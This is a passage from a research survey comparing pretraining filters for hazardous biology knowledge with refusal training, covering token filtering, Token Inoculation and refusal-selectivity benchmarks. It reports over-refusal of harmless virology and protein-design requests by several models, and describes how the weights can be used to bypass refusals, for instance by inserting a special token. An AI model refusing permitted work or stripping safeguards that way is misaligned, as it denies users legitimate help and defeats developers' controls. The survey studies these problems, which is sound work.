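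*DANGERLENS* (2026) compared models that received safety training directly with models that first trained on harmful examples and then received the same safety training. The two groups behaved about equally safely at first, but the models that had seen harmful examples were more susceptible to later harmful training. Easier access to a harmful concept may help a model recognize it but also make harmful behavior easier to restore.

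### Declining for lack of knowledge

A model can also decline because it lacks the knowledge to answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

They then examined the models with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features responded almost only to known items and others almost only to unknown ones, across all four types. One known-item feature responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and its unknown-item counterpart responded to the invented "Turquoise Submarine". The clearest features were in the middle layers.

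The researchers found these features in the base model, but the features also affected the chat model. Strengthening the unknown-item feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown items, and even a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-item feature could make the model invent facts about a player who did not exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning repurposed an existing ability to recognize familiar names.

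Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to work similarly. Features that lead it to say it can't answer are active by default in conversations, unless features for familiar people or topics suppress them. This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper he did not write. A filtered model could likewise recognize common biological terms in a question and answer confidently about a procedure it never learned.

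Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals on safety grounds share much of their internal basis. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set contained a question the model could not answer, a request it should refuse on safety grounds, and an acceptable version of each. They computed a direction for each kind of refusal by subtracting the activations for the acceptable prompts from those for the prompts the model should refuse. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. Differences between the reasons for refusing became pronounced only in the last layers.

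The two kinds of refusal share a direction but are not interchangeable. A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their acceptable versions correctly classified 80 to 86% of the knowledge cases. A probe trained on the knowledge cases correctly classified only 58 to 63% of the safety cases, when guessing would give 50%. Detecting that a model lacks an answer is therefore a poor guide to whether the request is dangerous. The researchers kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, so borderline requests might give less clear results.

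*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of refusals, including refusals of requests beyond a model's abilities and requests with missing information, and found less similar directions, with a typical cosine between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet steering along any of these directions had much the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, so a stronger push towards refusal does not make a model more selective. If a filter removes the information a model needs to tell a dangerous biology request from a harmless one, a developer may be able to get more refusals of the dangerous request only by accepting more refusals of the harmless one.

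### Three requests to a filtered model

None of these studies tested a model pretrained without text on a hazardous branch of biology and then given ordinary refusal training, so any prediction about such a model is an inference from their results. The prediction depends on how the danger appears in the request.

A model needs little biology to recognize the danger when a user states a harmful aim, such as making many people ill, and asks for help. Crime reports, novels and history books describe people who want to hurt others, and a narrow knowledge filter leaves most of that text in the corpus. Refusal training on other kinds of violence should also carry over, since those requests share the intention to hurt people. Filtering should therefore leave refusals of such requests largely intact, unless it also removes much of the general text about violence and its consequences.

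A technical request is harder to recognize as harmful when only an expert would notice the danger. For example, a user might ask how to adjust one step of a laboratory procedure without mentioning a purpose. An unfiltered model may have read enough to connect that step with a weapon, though it may not make the connection. A filtered model has probably learned neither the method nor its connection to a weapon. If so, any refusal must depend on something else, such as the unfamiliarity of the terms. That would fit the explanation that a filtered model can distinguish subjects it has seen from those it has not.

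Such refusals would also block harmless questions about the subject and miss dangerous questions phrased in everyday words. The filtered model would probably answer those dangerous questions vaguely or wrongly, so for this kind of request, filtering is likely to be better at preventing useful answers than at stopping the model from trying to answer.

In the last case, a user pastes in hazardous material and asks the model to explain or apply it. The open-book test showed that a filtered model's ignorance then no longer limits its answers. Ignorance may no longer prompt a refusal either, because assistants routinely use documents that users supply to answer questions about unfamiliar people and products. A refusal would then depend on the model recognizing the harm, which is the ability that filtering is most likely to have weakened for this subject.

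Filtering is therefore most likely to weaken refusals of pasted material, but the effect should vary with the passage. A news report about a weapon mentions casualties and attacks, which the model has learned about from other text. A methods section may list only materials, temperatures and times, which give little sign of danger to a model that lacks knowledge of the subject.

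## Refusal training on models that never learned the subject

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model must learn a subject before it can learn to refuse questions about it, using medicine in place of weapons. They pretrained models with and without medical text, gave them all the same chat training, and then taught each one to refuse medical questions while answering other requests. If models did need to learn the subject first, every filtered model should have done worse than the unfiltered one. Only one did clearly worse, and its filter had deleted whole documents, as the published weapons filters do.

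### Medicine as a stand-in

Medicine suited the experiment because a small model can learn some of it. Many tests of hazardous knowledge require abilities that appear only in large models, so small models already score at chance and filtering cannot lower their scores. The researchers pretrained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value.

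They defined medicine mainly by the topics covered in three multiple-choice medical tests. The definition includes symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology, virology and neurology, but not psychiatry, pregnancy, public health, epidemiology or non-medical genetics. The filtered training data could therefore still include text about how an epidemic spreads through a city, but not about what the virus does to a patient.

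To label single tokens, the researchers took a sparse autoencoder that others had trained on Gemma 2 9B's activations and picked 600 features with medical descriptions. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated at least one, even weakly, and was next to a token already counted as medical. The second rule is meant to catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", where a list of medical words would catch only "catheter".

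Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce the labels. It uses the text on both sides of a token to distinguish, for example, a virus in a patient from a virus in a computer. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.89. A separate classifier for whole documents scored 0.94.

Good labels would be harder to get for weapons than for medicine, since a sparse autoencoder may have no features for so narrow a subject. Rathi and Radford therefore also tried cruder labels. They had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents, then gave each token the label of its sentence or document. Token classifiers trained this way made only slightly worse filters. Token classifiers could also improve on labels from a weaker model, which document classifiers could not. But when the researchers flipped some labels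 at random, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective.

### Deleting documents, ignoring tokens, blanking tokens

The experiment compared document filtering with two kinds of token filtering. Loss masking leaves medical tokens out of the training loss but keeps them in the input, so the model can still use them to predict the ordinary words that follow. Token removal replaces the medical tokens with a placeholder.

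A document filter would probably keep a newspaper report on a footballer who tears a ligament and needs an operation, including the details of the surgery, because the report is mostly about football. Token removal would keep the text about the match and blank out the text about the injury.

Such mixed pages are common. The token classifier marked at least one token as medical in about 77% of the documents, while the document classifier flagged only 18%. Deleting the flagged documents would still leave some medical vocabulary in at least 59% of the original documents.

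The researchers measured how far filtering set a model back by calculating how much training compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model with token filtering, this was about one seven-thousandth of the compute used to train it. Filtering set larger models back more. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and did not change scores in other subjects.

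The models' free-form answers show more clearly what they had lost. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food and the bacterium responsible. The document-filtered model also mentioned food poisoning but blamed *Salmonella* and other wrong germs. The model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. The model trained with token removal described it as the formation of a new, larger cell. Claude Sonnet 4 graded answers like these for all the models. Token filtering cut the rate of correct answers by a factor of up to 20, and the rates of relevant and coherent answers by a factor of about three.

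Token removal was also the hardest filter to undo. The researchers trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models further on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. They did the same with a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's activations on a chosen subject. The RMU model needed the least text to catch up. Document filtering needed 1.5 times as much, loss masking 3 times and token removal 13 times. This matters for refusals because anyone who has a model's weights can train its refusals away, and after that only its lack of knowledge keeps it from answering.

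### Telling medicine from other text

Before any refusal training, Rathi and Radford tested whether the filtered models could still recognize medical text, the subject removed from their training data. They fitted linear probes to each model on about two million labelled tokens and measured how well the best probe distinguished medical tokens from others. The filtered models did only marginally worse than the unfiltered ones. The deficit was clearest in small models trained with token filtering, and it was smaller in larger models.

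As the token-filtered models got larger, they fell further behind the unfiltered models in knowledge of medicine but came closer to matching them at recognizing the subject. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model must know a subject to recognize it.

The probe's task was easy, though. The labels came from the same procedure that had produced the filter, so the probe only had to recover a distinction the researchers had already made in the training data. Half of the tokens in the classifier's training data were medical, and the rest came from anything else, including philosophy and old novels. A probe can also find a distinction that the model doesn't use when it answers, so the refusal test matters more.

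### The refusal test

To test refusal, the researchers started with the 1.8-billion-parameter models, which had already been through chat training on 460,000 examples, and trained them further on two sets of requests. They trained the models to give one-sentence refusals to questions from HealthSearchQA, a collection of health questions that people ask search engines, and to respond helpfully to general instructions from Alpaca. They then gave each model new requests from both sets and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge which replies were refusals. They repeated the refusal training with three random seeds.

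Refusal training worked best on the model trained with token removal, which refused medical questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals on Alpaca's general instructions. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered model, and also showed no notable increase in refusals on general instructions. The model trained with document filtering refused general instructions almost as often as medical questions.

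Since token removal doubled the refusal rate, and no rate can exceed 100%, the unfiltered model must have refused at most half of the medical questions, right after training on other questions from the same collection. By contrast, the chat models that Kissane and colleagues tested refused 90% of harmful instructions on average. The experiment therefore measured how readily a small model learns to refuse from rather light training. If a developer trained for longer, until the unfiltered model refused nearly everything it should, token removal could not double the rate. Its advantage would then be that the model needs fewer examples to learn to refuse, or perhaps it would have no advantage.

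Another possibility is that token removal made the model more ready to refuse, but no better at choosing what to refuse. The harmless requests in the test can't rule this out, because a request for a poem is so unlike a question about lung cancer that a model could become much more ready to refuse and still never refuse the poem. The test included no health questions that the model should answer, which would have distinguished the two explanations.

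Rathi and Radford also trained the models to refuse by producing a single special token instead of a sentence. The model trained with token removal again refused substantially more medical questions than the unfiltered model. The loss-masked model refused about as often as the unfiltered model, and the document-filtered model refused slightly less often. In the main result, a judge might have mistaken the token-filtered models' often muddled medical answers for refusals. This version helps address that doubt because refusals can be identified by checking for the special token.

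The second version also weakens the case against document filtering. With the special token, the document-filtered model seldom refused general instructions, even though only the form of the refusal had changed. The probes had also found it not much worse at identifying medical text. It could therefore probably tell medical requests from general ones in the main test, even though it refused harmless instructions there. It may have had trouble using a newly learned refusal sentence only where it applied, which a developer could perhaps fix with more examples or a different format.

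### Where the opposite expectation came from

Rathi and Radford call their result surprising because they would naturally expect filtering to work less well than teaching a model the dangerous material and then teaching it how to respond. They cite Jeff Wu's essay on racist text in support of this expectation, and experiments on toxicity by Longpre and colleagues and by Li and colleagues as evidence that exposure helps.

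Wu's essay *Filtering vs finetuning* contains no experiment. Apart from the comparison with raising a child, its argument is about generalization. Even if a developer removes every racist document, a user can still ask the model for an essay supporting a racist thesis, and the response depends on how the model generalizes from what it has read to a request it wasn't prepared for. Fine-tuning addresses that request directly. Wu admits that fine-tuning is harder, because it requires good examples, probably with people involved, and difficult decisions about what the model should do. He sees having to make those decisions as an advantage, since filtering lets developers postpone them. He has no strong opinion on what developers should do in the short run.

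Wu predicted that filtering would work less well as models improved, but in the new medical experiments it worked better as the models grew. The prediction and the result don't directly conflict. A model may be able to work out contempt for a group from everything else that people write, but not the treatment for a blood clot. Wu was also thinking of models far more capable than one with 1.8 billion parameters.

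### Seen and unseen tokens

Rathi and Radford say their result does not contradict the toxicity experiments. Detecting toxicity requires distinguishing two uses of familiar words, but they think that in refusal training on a filtered subject, the model only has to distinguish tokens it has been trained on from tokens it has not.

Training could exploit this difference, because fine-tuning adjusts a model until its outputs match the examples and can use any property that tells the examples apart. In this experiment, every request that called for a refusal came from the missing subject, and almost every other request came from subjects the model had studied, so unfamiliarity alone would be enough to sort them nearly perfectly. The model would not need to represent anything about medicine or any reason for declining to discuss it. Rathi and Radford say that, for their purposes, the model need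 only refuse questions it has no answer to. Such a mechanism would resemble the unknown-item features that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2, which made a chat model decline questions about people and songs it had no facts about.

The ranking of the filters by refusal quality partly fits this account. Token removal, which leaves medical words least familiar to the model, produced the best refusals. Loss masking produced middling ones, and it leaves the words partly familiar because the model reads them without learning to predict them. Document filtering produced the worst refusals, and it leaves medical words scattered through pages on other subjects.

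The unfiltered model, however, does not fit the pattern. It was trained on the most medical text, yet it did about as well as the model with loss masking and far better than the one with document filtering. Perhaps a model can learn the refusals either by knowing the subject well or by recognizing it as unfamiliar, and document filtering leaves a model poorly equipped to do either. This is a guess, and the special-token version gives it little support, since document filtering lagged only slightly there.

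A direct test would be to filter out a second, harmless subject, such as sailing, and train the model to refuse only medical questions. If unfamiliarity causes the refusals, the model should also refuse questions about sailing, unless the training includes sailing questions with proper answers.

### Distinctions within the filtered subject

Rathi and Radford ran a related test. They fitted probes to distinguish text from the neurology and infectious disease sections of medRxiv, an archive of medical papers. If a filtered model only detects that medical text is unusual, it should represent both sections in much the same way, and the probes should have trouble separating them.

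The token-filtered models were about as good as the unfiltered model at telling either field from non-medical text, but substantially worse at telling the two fields apart. The researchers conclude that filtering does not allow fine control over several filtered subjects. A developer who removed both virology and nuclear engineering could train a model to refuse both, but might struggle to make it treat them differently.

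The document-filtered model separated the two fields better than the token-filtered ones did, possibly because it had picked up a rough idea of the subject from stray mentions, as its answer about botulism suggests. Token removal therefore gave the best results in the refusal test but left models least able to distinguish topics within the subject. On this evidence, a developer who wants a model to refuse everything medical would choose token removal, while one who wants it to answer some medical questions and decline others has a reason to avoid it.

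The probes for this test used models with only 61 million parameters, the smallest in the comparison. At that size, the token-filtered models were also worse at telling medical tokens from others, but larger ones caught up. Larger models might catch up on this test too, but there is less reason to expect it, because they can learn a lot from general text about what is not medicine but little about how neurology differs from infectious disease.

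For weapons, a model needs to distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones within the same subject. Harmless and dangerous questions about viruses share most of their vocabulary, and they would be equally unfamiliar to a model that had never read about the subject. If the model refused questions because they were unfamiliar, it would refuse both kinds. The experiment suggests that a filtered model can learn to recognize whether a question belongs to a subject, but may be worse at learning which questions within that subject are dangerous.

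### From medicine to weapons

The task was probably easier for medicine than it would be for bioweapons, because medicine has a large vocabulary of its own and a broad filter can make nearly all of it unfamiliar to the model. Dangerous biology shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary laboratory work, and a method is often dangerous because of how its steps are combined. If a filter removes only those combinations, the model will still have learned the words from harmless text, as Rathi and Radford describe for toxicity. Their explanation implies that unfamiliarity should help refusals when the filter is broad and help much less when it is narrow. However, a broad filter also makes more harmless science unfamiliar.

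Health questions from the public also show no sign of bad intent, and the only reason to decline them is the one the experimenters supplied. A model trained to refuse weapons requests could draw on what it has read about murder, war and terrorism. That would help filtered and unfiltered models alike, and could shrink the gap between them, whichever does better.

The test would have been more realistic with harmless questions just outside the filter, and adding them would have taken little effort. They could have covered psychiatry, pregnancy and public health, which the researchers' definition of medicine left in the corpus. A model that refuses to explain lung cancer but still answers a question about sleep during pregnancy has learned a useful boundary. Because the test compared medical questions with general instructions, it cannot show whether any of the models learned such a boundary.

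The researchers repeated only the refusal training with three random seeds, so we don't know how much the results would vary if they pretrained the models again. Small differences, such as the one between loss masking and no filter, are therefore weak evidence. The advantage of token removal over no filter is more reliable because it appeared with both kinds of refusal, though the researchers report a doubling only for the one-sentence refusals.

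Existing filtered models most resemble the arm of the experiment that did worst, because Chen and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues both removed whole documents. Their models may still be able to learn selective refusals, since the corpora, subjects and model sizes all differ from the experiment's, and the over-refusal in the medical test nearly vanished when the form of the refusal changed. But the success of token removal is not evidence that those models would be easy to train.

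Token removal might also change how a model responds when a user pastes in hazardous material. The document-filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could answer questions about an abstract in the prompt, but a model that has never seen a subject's vocabulary may not be able to. Rathi and Radford noticed that their filtered models repeated medical terms from a question but almost always misused them. Their refusal test contained only short questions, so it doesn't show how the models would handle a pasted paper or whether they would refuse to discuss one.

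Rathi and Radford see pretraining filters as one safeguard among several, and think that filtering and refusal training can reinforce each other. They concede that filters are hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses, where a developer cares more about what the model does for a given user than about what it has learned. For a private model, they suggest offering the filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. A developer could make the capable version from the filtered one by adding the missing material late in training, which would cost much less than starting again. In their measurements, filtering was about ten times less effective when it began only after 40% of training, which supports filtering early.

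Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend with model size could reverse. A capable enough model might learn a dangerous subject from the few documents that slip past the filter, or from a handful of examples found with a search tool. The model would then no longer be ignorant of the subject, and any refusals that relied on the subject being unfamiliar would become less reliable. They expect filtering to remain of some use even then, because a model without ready knowledge would have to reason at length in writing before it could answer, which would give a separate safety classifier more text in which to spot the danger.

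## Refusing hazardous biology while answering harmless biology

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Seunghyun Lee, Dongyoon Han and Sangdoo Yun of NAVER AI Lab tested whether models could separate dangerous biology questions from harmless ones. Rathi and Radford's refusal test did not measure this kind of distinction within a subject. Lee, Han and Yun found that models refused hazardous biology more selectively when they retained more knowledge of it. This is the most direct evidence so far that removing hazardous knowledge could make refusals less precise, although the study included no model pretrained on filtered data.

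### Marking hazardous sentences

Lee and colleagues' method, Token Inoculation, adapts inoculation prompting, which Tan, Woodruff and colleagues proposed in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) for fine-tuning data that teaches a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In inoculation prompting, the training examples include an added instruction to show the unwanted trait. When the model is later used without that instruction, it shows much less of the trait than it would after ordinary fine-tuning.

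Token Inoculation replaces the instruction with a special token that means nothing to the model at first. The researchers start with a finished chat model and continue its pretraining on 5,000 documents from a collection of hazardous biology papers, mixed with 10,000 general documents from Wikipedia. They place the token in front of the roughly 40% of sentences in the papers that score above a hazard threshold.

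They then fine-tune the model on three kinds of example. The first is 2,000 questions based on the hazardous papers, each with the token just before the correct answer. The second is 500 of the same questions without the token, each followed by a refusal. The third is about 7,000 ordinary examples covering general chat, common sense and school science, which keep the model helpful on other subjects. The token is absent in normal use, so the model refuses hazardous questions even though it has learned to answer them.

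The hazard score is crude because it measures whether a sentence is closer in meaning to sample sentences with laboratory terms, such as "plasmid" and "CRISPR", or to ones with clinical terms, such as "patient" and "questionnaire". In a paper on the Epstein-Barr virus, it flagged a sentence of textbook immunology explaining that natural killer cells and T cells control infected cells. The model may therefore have learned to separate laboratory biology from clinical biology, which only partly matches the distinction between dangerous and harmless biology.

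### Fewer refusals of harmless virology

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, Token Inoculation lowered its WMDP-Bio accuracy from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals do not count as correct answers. Its average on MMLU questions in biology, virology and non-scientific subjects fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%.

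For comparison, the researchers gave the same model plain refusal training, which used the refusals and ordinary examples but none of the hazardous answers. This lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy further, to 1.9%, but also cut the MMLU average to 47.9%. They describe this as halving the average, though the drop is closer to two-fifths. The model refused 97 of the 166 MMLU virology questions after plain refusal training, compared with 33 after Token Inoculation.

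Because plain refusal training might have been too strong, the researchers varied the number of refusals from 250 to 2,000. No setting matched Token Inoculation's accuracy on harmless questions at the same accuracy on hazardous ones. The results of plain refusal training varied widely between runs, however. On a combined score for safety and usefulness that runs from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.42 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.35, while Token Inoculation averaged 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.03.

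The benefit was less uniform in other models. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions ranged from 17.4% to 30.2%, although *Mark, Don't Erase* summarizes it as near 18% across all sizes and model families. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.1-8B kept only 78% of their original MMLU average, compared with 93% for the main model. Token Inoculation still had the best combined score in all five models.

Multiple-choice answers are single letters, which carry little information, so the researchers also asked the questions without answer options and had a language model grade the replies. In three other gradings, they had replies to hazardous questions checked for usable detail, such as quantities or procedures. The table counts a reply if it was judged to contain such detail in any of the three. The table also includes the unlearning method RMU.

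| Qwen2.5-14B, open-ended | Hazardous: refused | Hazardous: correct | Hazardous: usable detail | Virology: refused | Virology: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.5% | 42.7% | 45.0% | 0.0% | 34.3% |
| Token Inoculation | 87.9% | 5.3% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 29.5% |
| Plain refusal training | 94.7% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 48.2% | 21.7% |
| RMU | 0.4% | 8.4% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 24.7% |

Plain refusal training was the safest method by this measure. It refused more hazardous questions than Token Inoculation and let through about half as much usable detail. But it also refused 80 of the 166 harmless virology questions, while Token Inoculation refused 50, or nearly a third. Each row comes from a single training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

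The RMU result is relevant to filtering because it shows what can happen when a model loses knowledge but receives no refusal training. The RMU model answered almost every hazardous question, usually wrongly, and some of the wrong answers still contained details that could help someone cause harm. Unlearning may leave more fragments of knowledge than filtering does, so a filtered model's answers might contain fewer of these details.

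### Measuring selectivity

To compare how precisely models refuse, Lee and colleagues divide the refusal rate on harmless questions by the rate on hazardous ones and subtract the result from 1:

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on harmless questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions).

A model scores 1 if it refuses only hazardous questions, 0 if it refuses hazardous and harmless questions equally often, and below 0 if it refuses harmless questions more often. With virology as the harmless subject, the open-ended results give 1 − 30.1/87.9 ≈ 0.66 for Token Inoculation and 1 − 48.2/94.7 ≈ 0.49 for plain refusal training.

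Because the formula uses a ratio, it can give a high score to a model that rarely refuses anything. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Youden's J, the refusal rate on hazardous requests minus the rate on harmless ones. In its tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17.0% of requests in the riskiest group and 3.8% in the harmless group, while Claude Opus 4.5 refused 100% and 32.9%. The ratio gives Gemini the higher selectivity, 0.78 against 0.67. Youden's J gives Gemini 0.13 and Claude 0.67, which better reflects Gemini's low refusal rate on risky requests.

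Token Inoculation does better than plain refusal training on both measures. The difference in refusal rates is 57.8 points for Token Inoculation and 46.5 points for plain refusal training.

### Varying what the model knows

Token Inoculation differs from plain refusal training in several ways, so its better selectivity does not by itself show that knowledge of the hazard helps. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a randomized experiment. They repeatedly fine-tuned the same continued-pretrained model, changing only the share of the 2,000 hazardous questions that came with a correct answer. They used five levels from 30% to 100%, with five random seeds at each. They kept only runs that refused at least some hazardous questions and did not refuse too many virology questions, which excluded one run and left 24.

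They measured each model's retained knowledge by its accuracy on hazardous questions with the token present. As expected, more correct answers in training led to higher retained accuracy. Models with higher retained accuracy also tended to refuse more selectively when the token was absent. The Spearman correlation, which compares how the runs rank on the two measures and ranges from −1 to 1, was 0.54. This is unlikely to be due to chance, but many runs didn't follow the trend.

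The correlation of 0.54 is weaker causal evidence than it appears. The researchers randomized the share of correct answers, but the correlation is with retained accuracy, which also varies for other reasons. A run that happened to train well could score higher on both retained accuracy and selectivity. In a version with longer written answers and 15 runs, selectivity had a correlation of 0.68 with retained accuracy but 0.52 with the share of correct answers, and the second correlation was barely statistically significant.

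Training on wrong answers also does more than leave a model ignorant. At the lowest level, most of the training answers were wrong, and 30% is little better than guessing on four-option questions. The model had already learned much of this biology in pretraining, so it was being trained to contradict what it had learned. That could disrupt its understanding of the subject more than never having read about it would. The experiment shows that corrupting hazardous knowledge makes refusals somewhat less selective, but filtering might have a smaller or larger effect.

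Lee and colleagues suggest that knowledge may help because, to answer a hazardous question when the token is present, a model has to represent what kind of answer the question calls for. It can then use the same representation to decide whether to refuse when the token is absent. The model's activations just before it replied are consistent with this. The activations for hazardous and virology questions overlapped a great deal, and after plain refusal training, the model was equally likely to refuse overlapping questions from either set. After Token Inoculation, the refusal rate for the most hazardous-looking questions reached 100% on WMDP-Bio but only about a third on virology.

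### Other possible causes and the need to guard the weights

The ordinary examples in the biology experiment included no harmless questions about advanced biology. Plain refusal training therefore gave the model examples of refusing research-level biology questions and of answering only much easier or unrelated ones, so the model had little reason to learn that some research-level biology is acceptable. The biology comparison did not test adding harmless virology questions with proper answers, which is a simpler remedy than a special token.

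When the researchers applied Token Inoculation to cybersecurity, they added about 3,000 harmless security questions because they expected the model to refuse too much without them. The method again kept more harmless knowledge than the alternatives at the same accuracy on hazardous questions. The lack of such harmless examples in the biology experiment therefore may not explain the method's whole benefit there, although it could explain much of the damage from plain refusal training.

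Marking sentences during continued pretraining also contributed. Without the marks but with the rest of the method, WMDP-Bio accuracy fell only to 36.9%, compared with 17.9% for the full method. Virology accuracy was slightly higher without the marks, at 50.4% against 48.2%. The marks thus mainly strengthened refusals of hazardous questions, while the training on hazardous answers limited how much those refusals spread to harmless questions.

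The method depends on the developer keeping control of the model's weights. When the researchers inserted the token at the start of the reply, Qwen2.5-14B refused none of the WMDP-Bio questions and answered 80.4% correctly. Anyone with the weights could do the same. A knowledge filter suits an openly released model better because it leaves much less knowledge to recover.

Users of a private model cannot unlock the answers by typing the token into a question. Adding it raised refusals of hazardous questions slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%. When the software split the token into ordinary pieces of text, refusals of hazardous questions rose to 97.3%, but refusals of virology questions also rose, from 25.3% to 77.7%. The model's selectivity was therefore fragile, since a few meaningless characters were enough to make it refuse most harmless virology questions.

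Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues warn in *Don't Inoculate Everything* that inoculation prompting can leave a model with hidden triggers, so prompts can bring out the unwanted trait without directly asking for it. A model might also give hazardous answers this way. A special token may be less prone to this problem than an instruction in ordinary words, because normal prompts never resemble the token, but that needs testing.

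### Knowledge is not enough

Released models can know a great deal of biology and still not refuse selectively. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models on 398 prompts that they thought models should refuse for the general public and 144 that they thought models should answer. Experts wrote all the prompts and deliberately made many of the harmless ones similar to those that should be refused. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the first group, the most of any model, but failed to answer 23.7% of the second. Its unnecessary refusals were concentrated in the subjects closest to hazardous biology, so a test of general biology would have missed most of them.

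Refusing more hazardous prompts does not always mean answering fewer harmless ones. Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro twice, some weeks apart, and its refusals of hazardous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5% with almost no change in its answers to harmless ones. The improvement coincided with a switch to blocking requests outside the model, so it is probably weak evidence of how well the model itself could tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

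Weidener and colleagues controlled the wording more tightly. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Within each set, the task stayed the same while the target changed from an ordinary human protein to one from a more dangerous organism or a toxin. Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% of the riskiest requests but also 91.5% of the harmless ones, while Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of the riskiest and 3.0% of the harmless. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, refusals of harmless requests rose from 33.3% to 76.6%, while refusals of the riskiest were already at 100%. The newer model probably did not know less biology, so a change in the developer's safeguards better explains why it was less selective.

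The labels are debatable because they depend on the target, not on what the user wants to do with it. One of the requests labeled riskiest is for a protein that binds a bacterial toxin. Such a protein could be a step toward a treatment, but a model that refuses the request gets credit for caution, even if an expert would have answered it.

A request can also involve hazardous material that its wording does not reveal. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. In one of the fictional tasks, the user asks for help producing a protein from an attached file, and only analyzing the sequence reveals that the protein is a toxin. One routine task names a snake toxin but resembles antivenom development.

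Most of the 16 setups refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, which would make their selectivity negative. Setups that refused more hazardous tasks also tended to refuse more routine ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues infer that refusals depended mostly on surface wording. Safety filters outside the models caused most refusals, so the results mainly describe those filters. When asked to judge whether a task was safe, some models caught slightly more of the concealed hazards, but the filters let through too few tasks for a firm conclusion.

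Small models can have the same problem. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026), a preliminary study from a weekend hackathon, found that two open models flagged 83 to 87% of harmless biology as hazardous. Some models refused questions about growing psilocybin mushrooms more often than questions about truly hazardous biology, which suggests they had learned what is illegal or notorious better than what is dangerous.

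### Whole subjects and fine lines

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee and colleagues found that knowledge of the hazardous material made refusals more selective, while in the medical experiment, Rathi and Radford got their best refusals from a model that knew almost no medicine. These results seem to conflict, but the models had to make different distinctions. Unfamiliarity could be enough to separate health questions from general requests, but not to separate hazardous questions from harmless virology if a model had read about neither.

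A model may therefore easily refuse a whole unlearned subject yet fail to make fine distinctions within it. Rathi and Radford's probes also suggest this, since their token-filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Results from Son and colleagues suggest that unfamiliarity is easier to detect than harm. Even with closely matched prompts, their probes were 95 to 96% accurate at detecting questions a model could not answer, but only 82 to 86% accurate at detecting requests it should refuse on safety grounds. Refusal training could therefore teach a filtered model to refuse unfamiliar questions without teaching it to recognize harmful ones.

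This explanation fits both results, but neither study tests it fully. Rathi and Radford did not test refusals within medicine, and Lee and colleagues used only models whose original pretraining data included text about the hazardous subject.

How well a filtered model could make the finer distinction probably depends on exactly what the filter removes. If it removed only the dangerous part of virology, the model's knowledge would end roughly where refusals should begin. Unfamiliarity would then be a more relevant signal, though perhaps a faint one, since most of the vocabulary would still be familiar.

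Marshall and colleagues recommend a narrow filter that removes only topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as how to obtain live samples of the most dangerous pathogens. A wider range of research with both good and bad uses would stay in the training data, and the model would answer questions about it from verified scientists but refuse them from the general public. The model would therefore have studied the subjects on which it most often has to choose between refusing and answering, which is where the findings of Lee and colleagues suggest that knowledge helps.

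## Labelling or rewriting harmful text instead of removing it

A developer can keep harmful text in a corpus but label it as harmful, or rewrite it to explain the harm. In the most direct comparison with filtering, a model trained only on the safest text complied with more harmful requests than a model trained on everything, while models that also trained on rewritten text complied with fewer. This suggests that a broad filter for harmful text can weaken refusals. It is weaker evidence about filtering out weapons knowledge, because labelling and rewriting can leave in the facts that such a filter is meant to remove.

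### Early labels

A base model trained on a mixed corpus learns to write the mixture. Roughly, it assigns a passage *x* the probability

p(x) = p(good) · p(x | good) + p(bad) · p(x | bad),

where p(good) and p(bad) are the shares of good and bad text in the corpus. A filter tries to remove the second term. Labels let the model learn what each kind looks like, and a user can then request the good kind by putting its label in the prompt.

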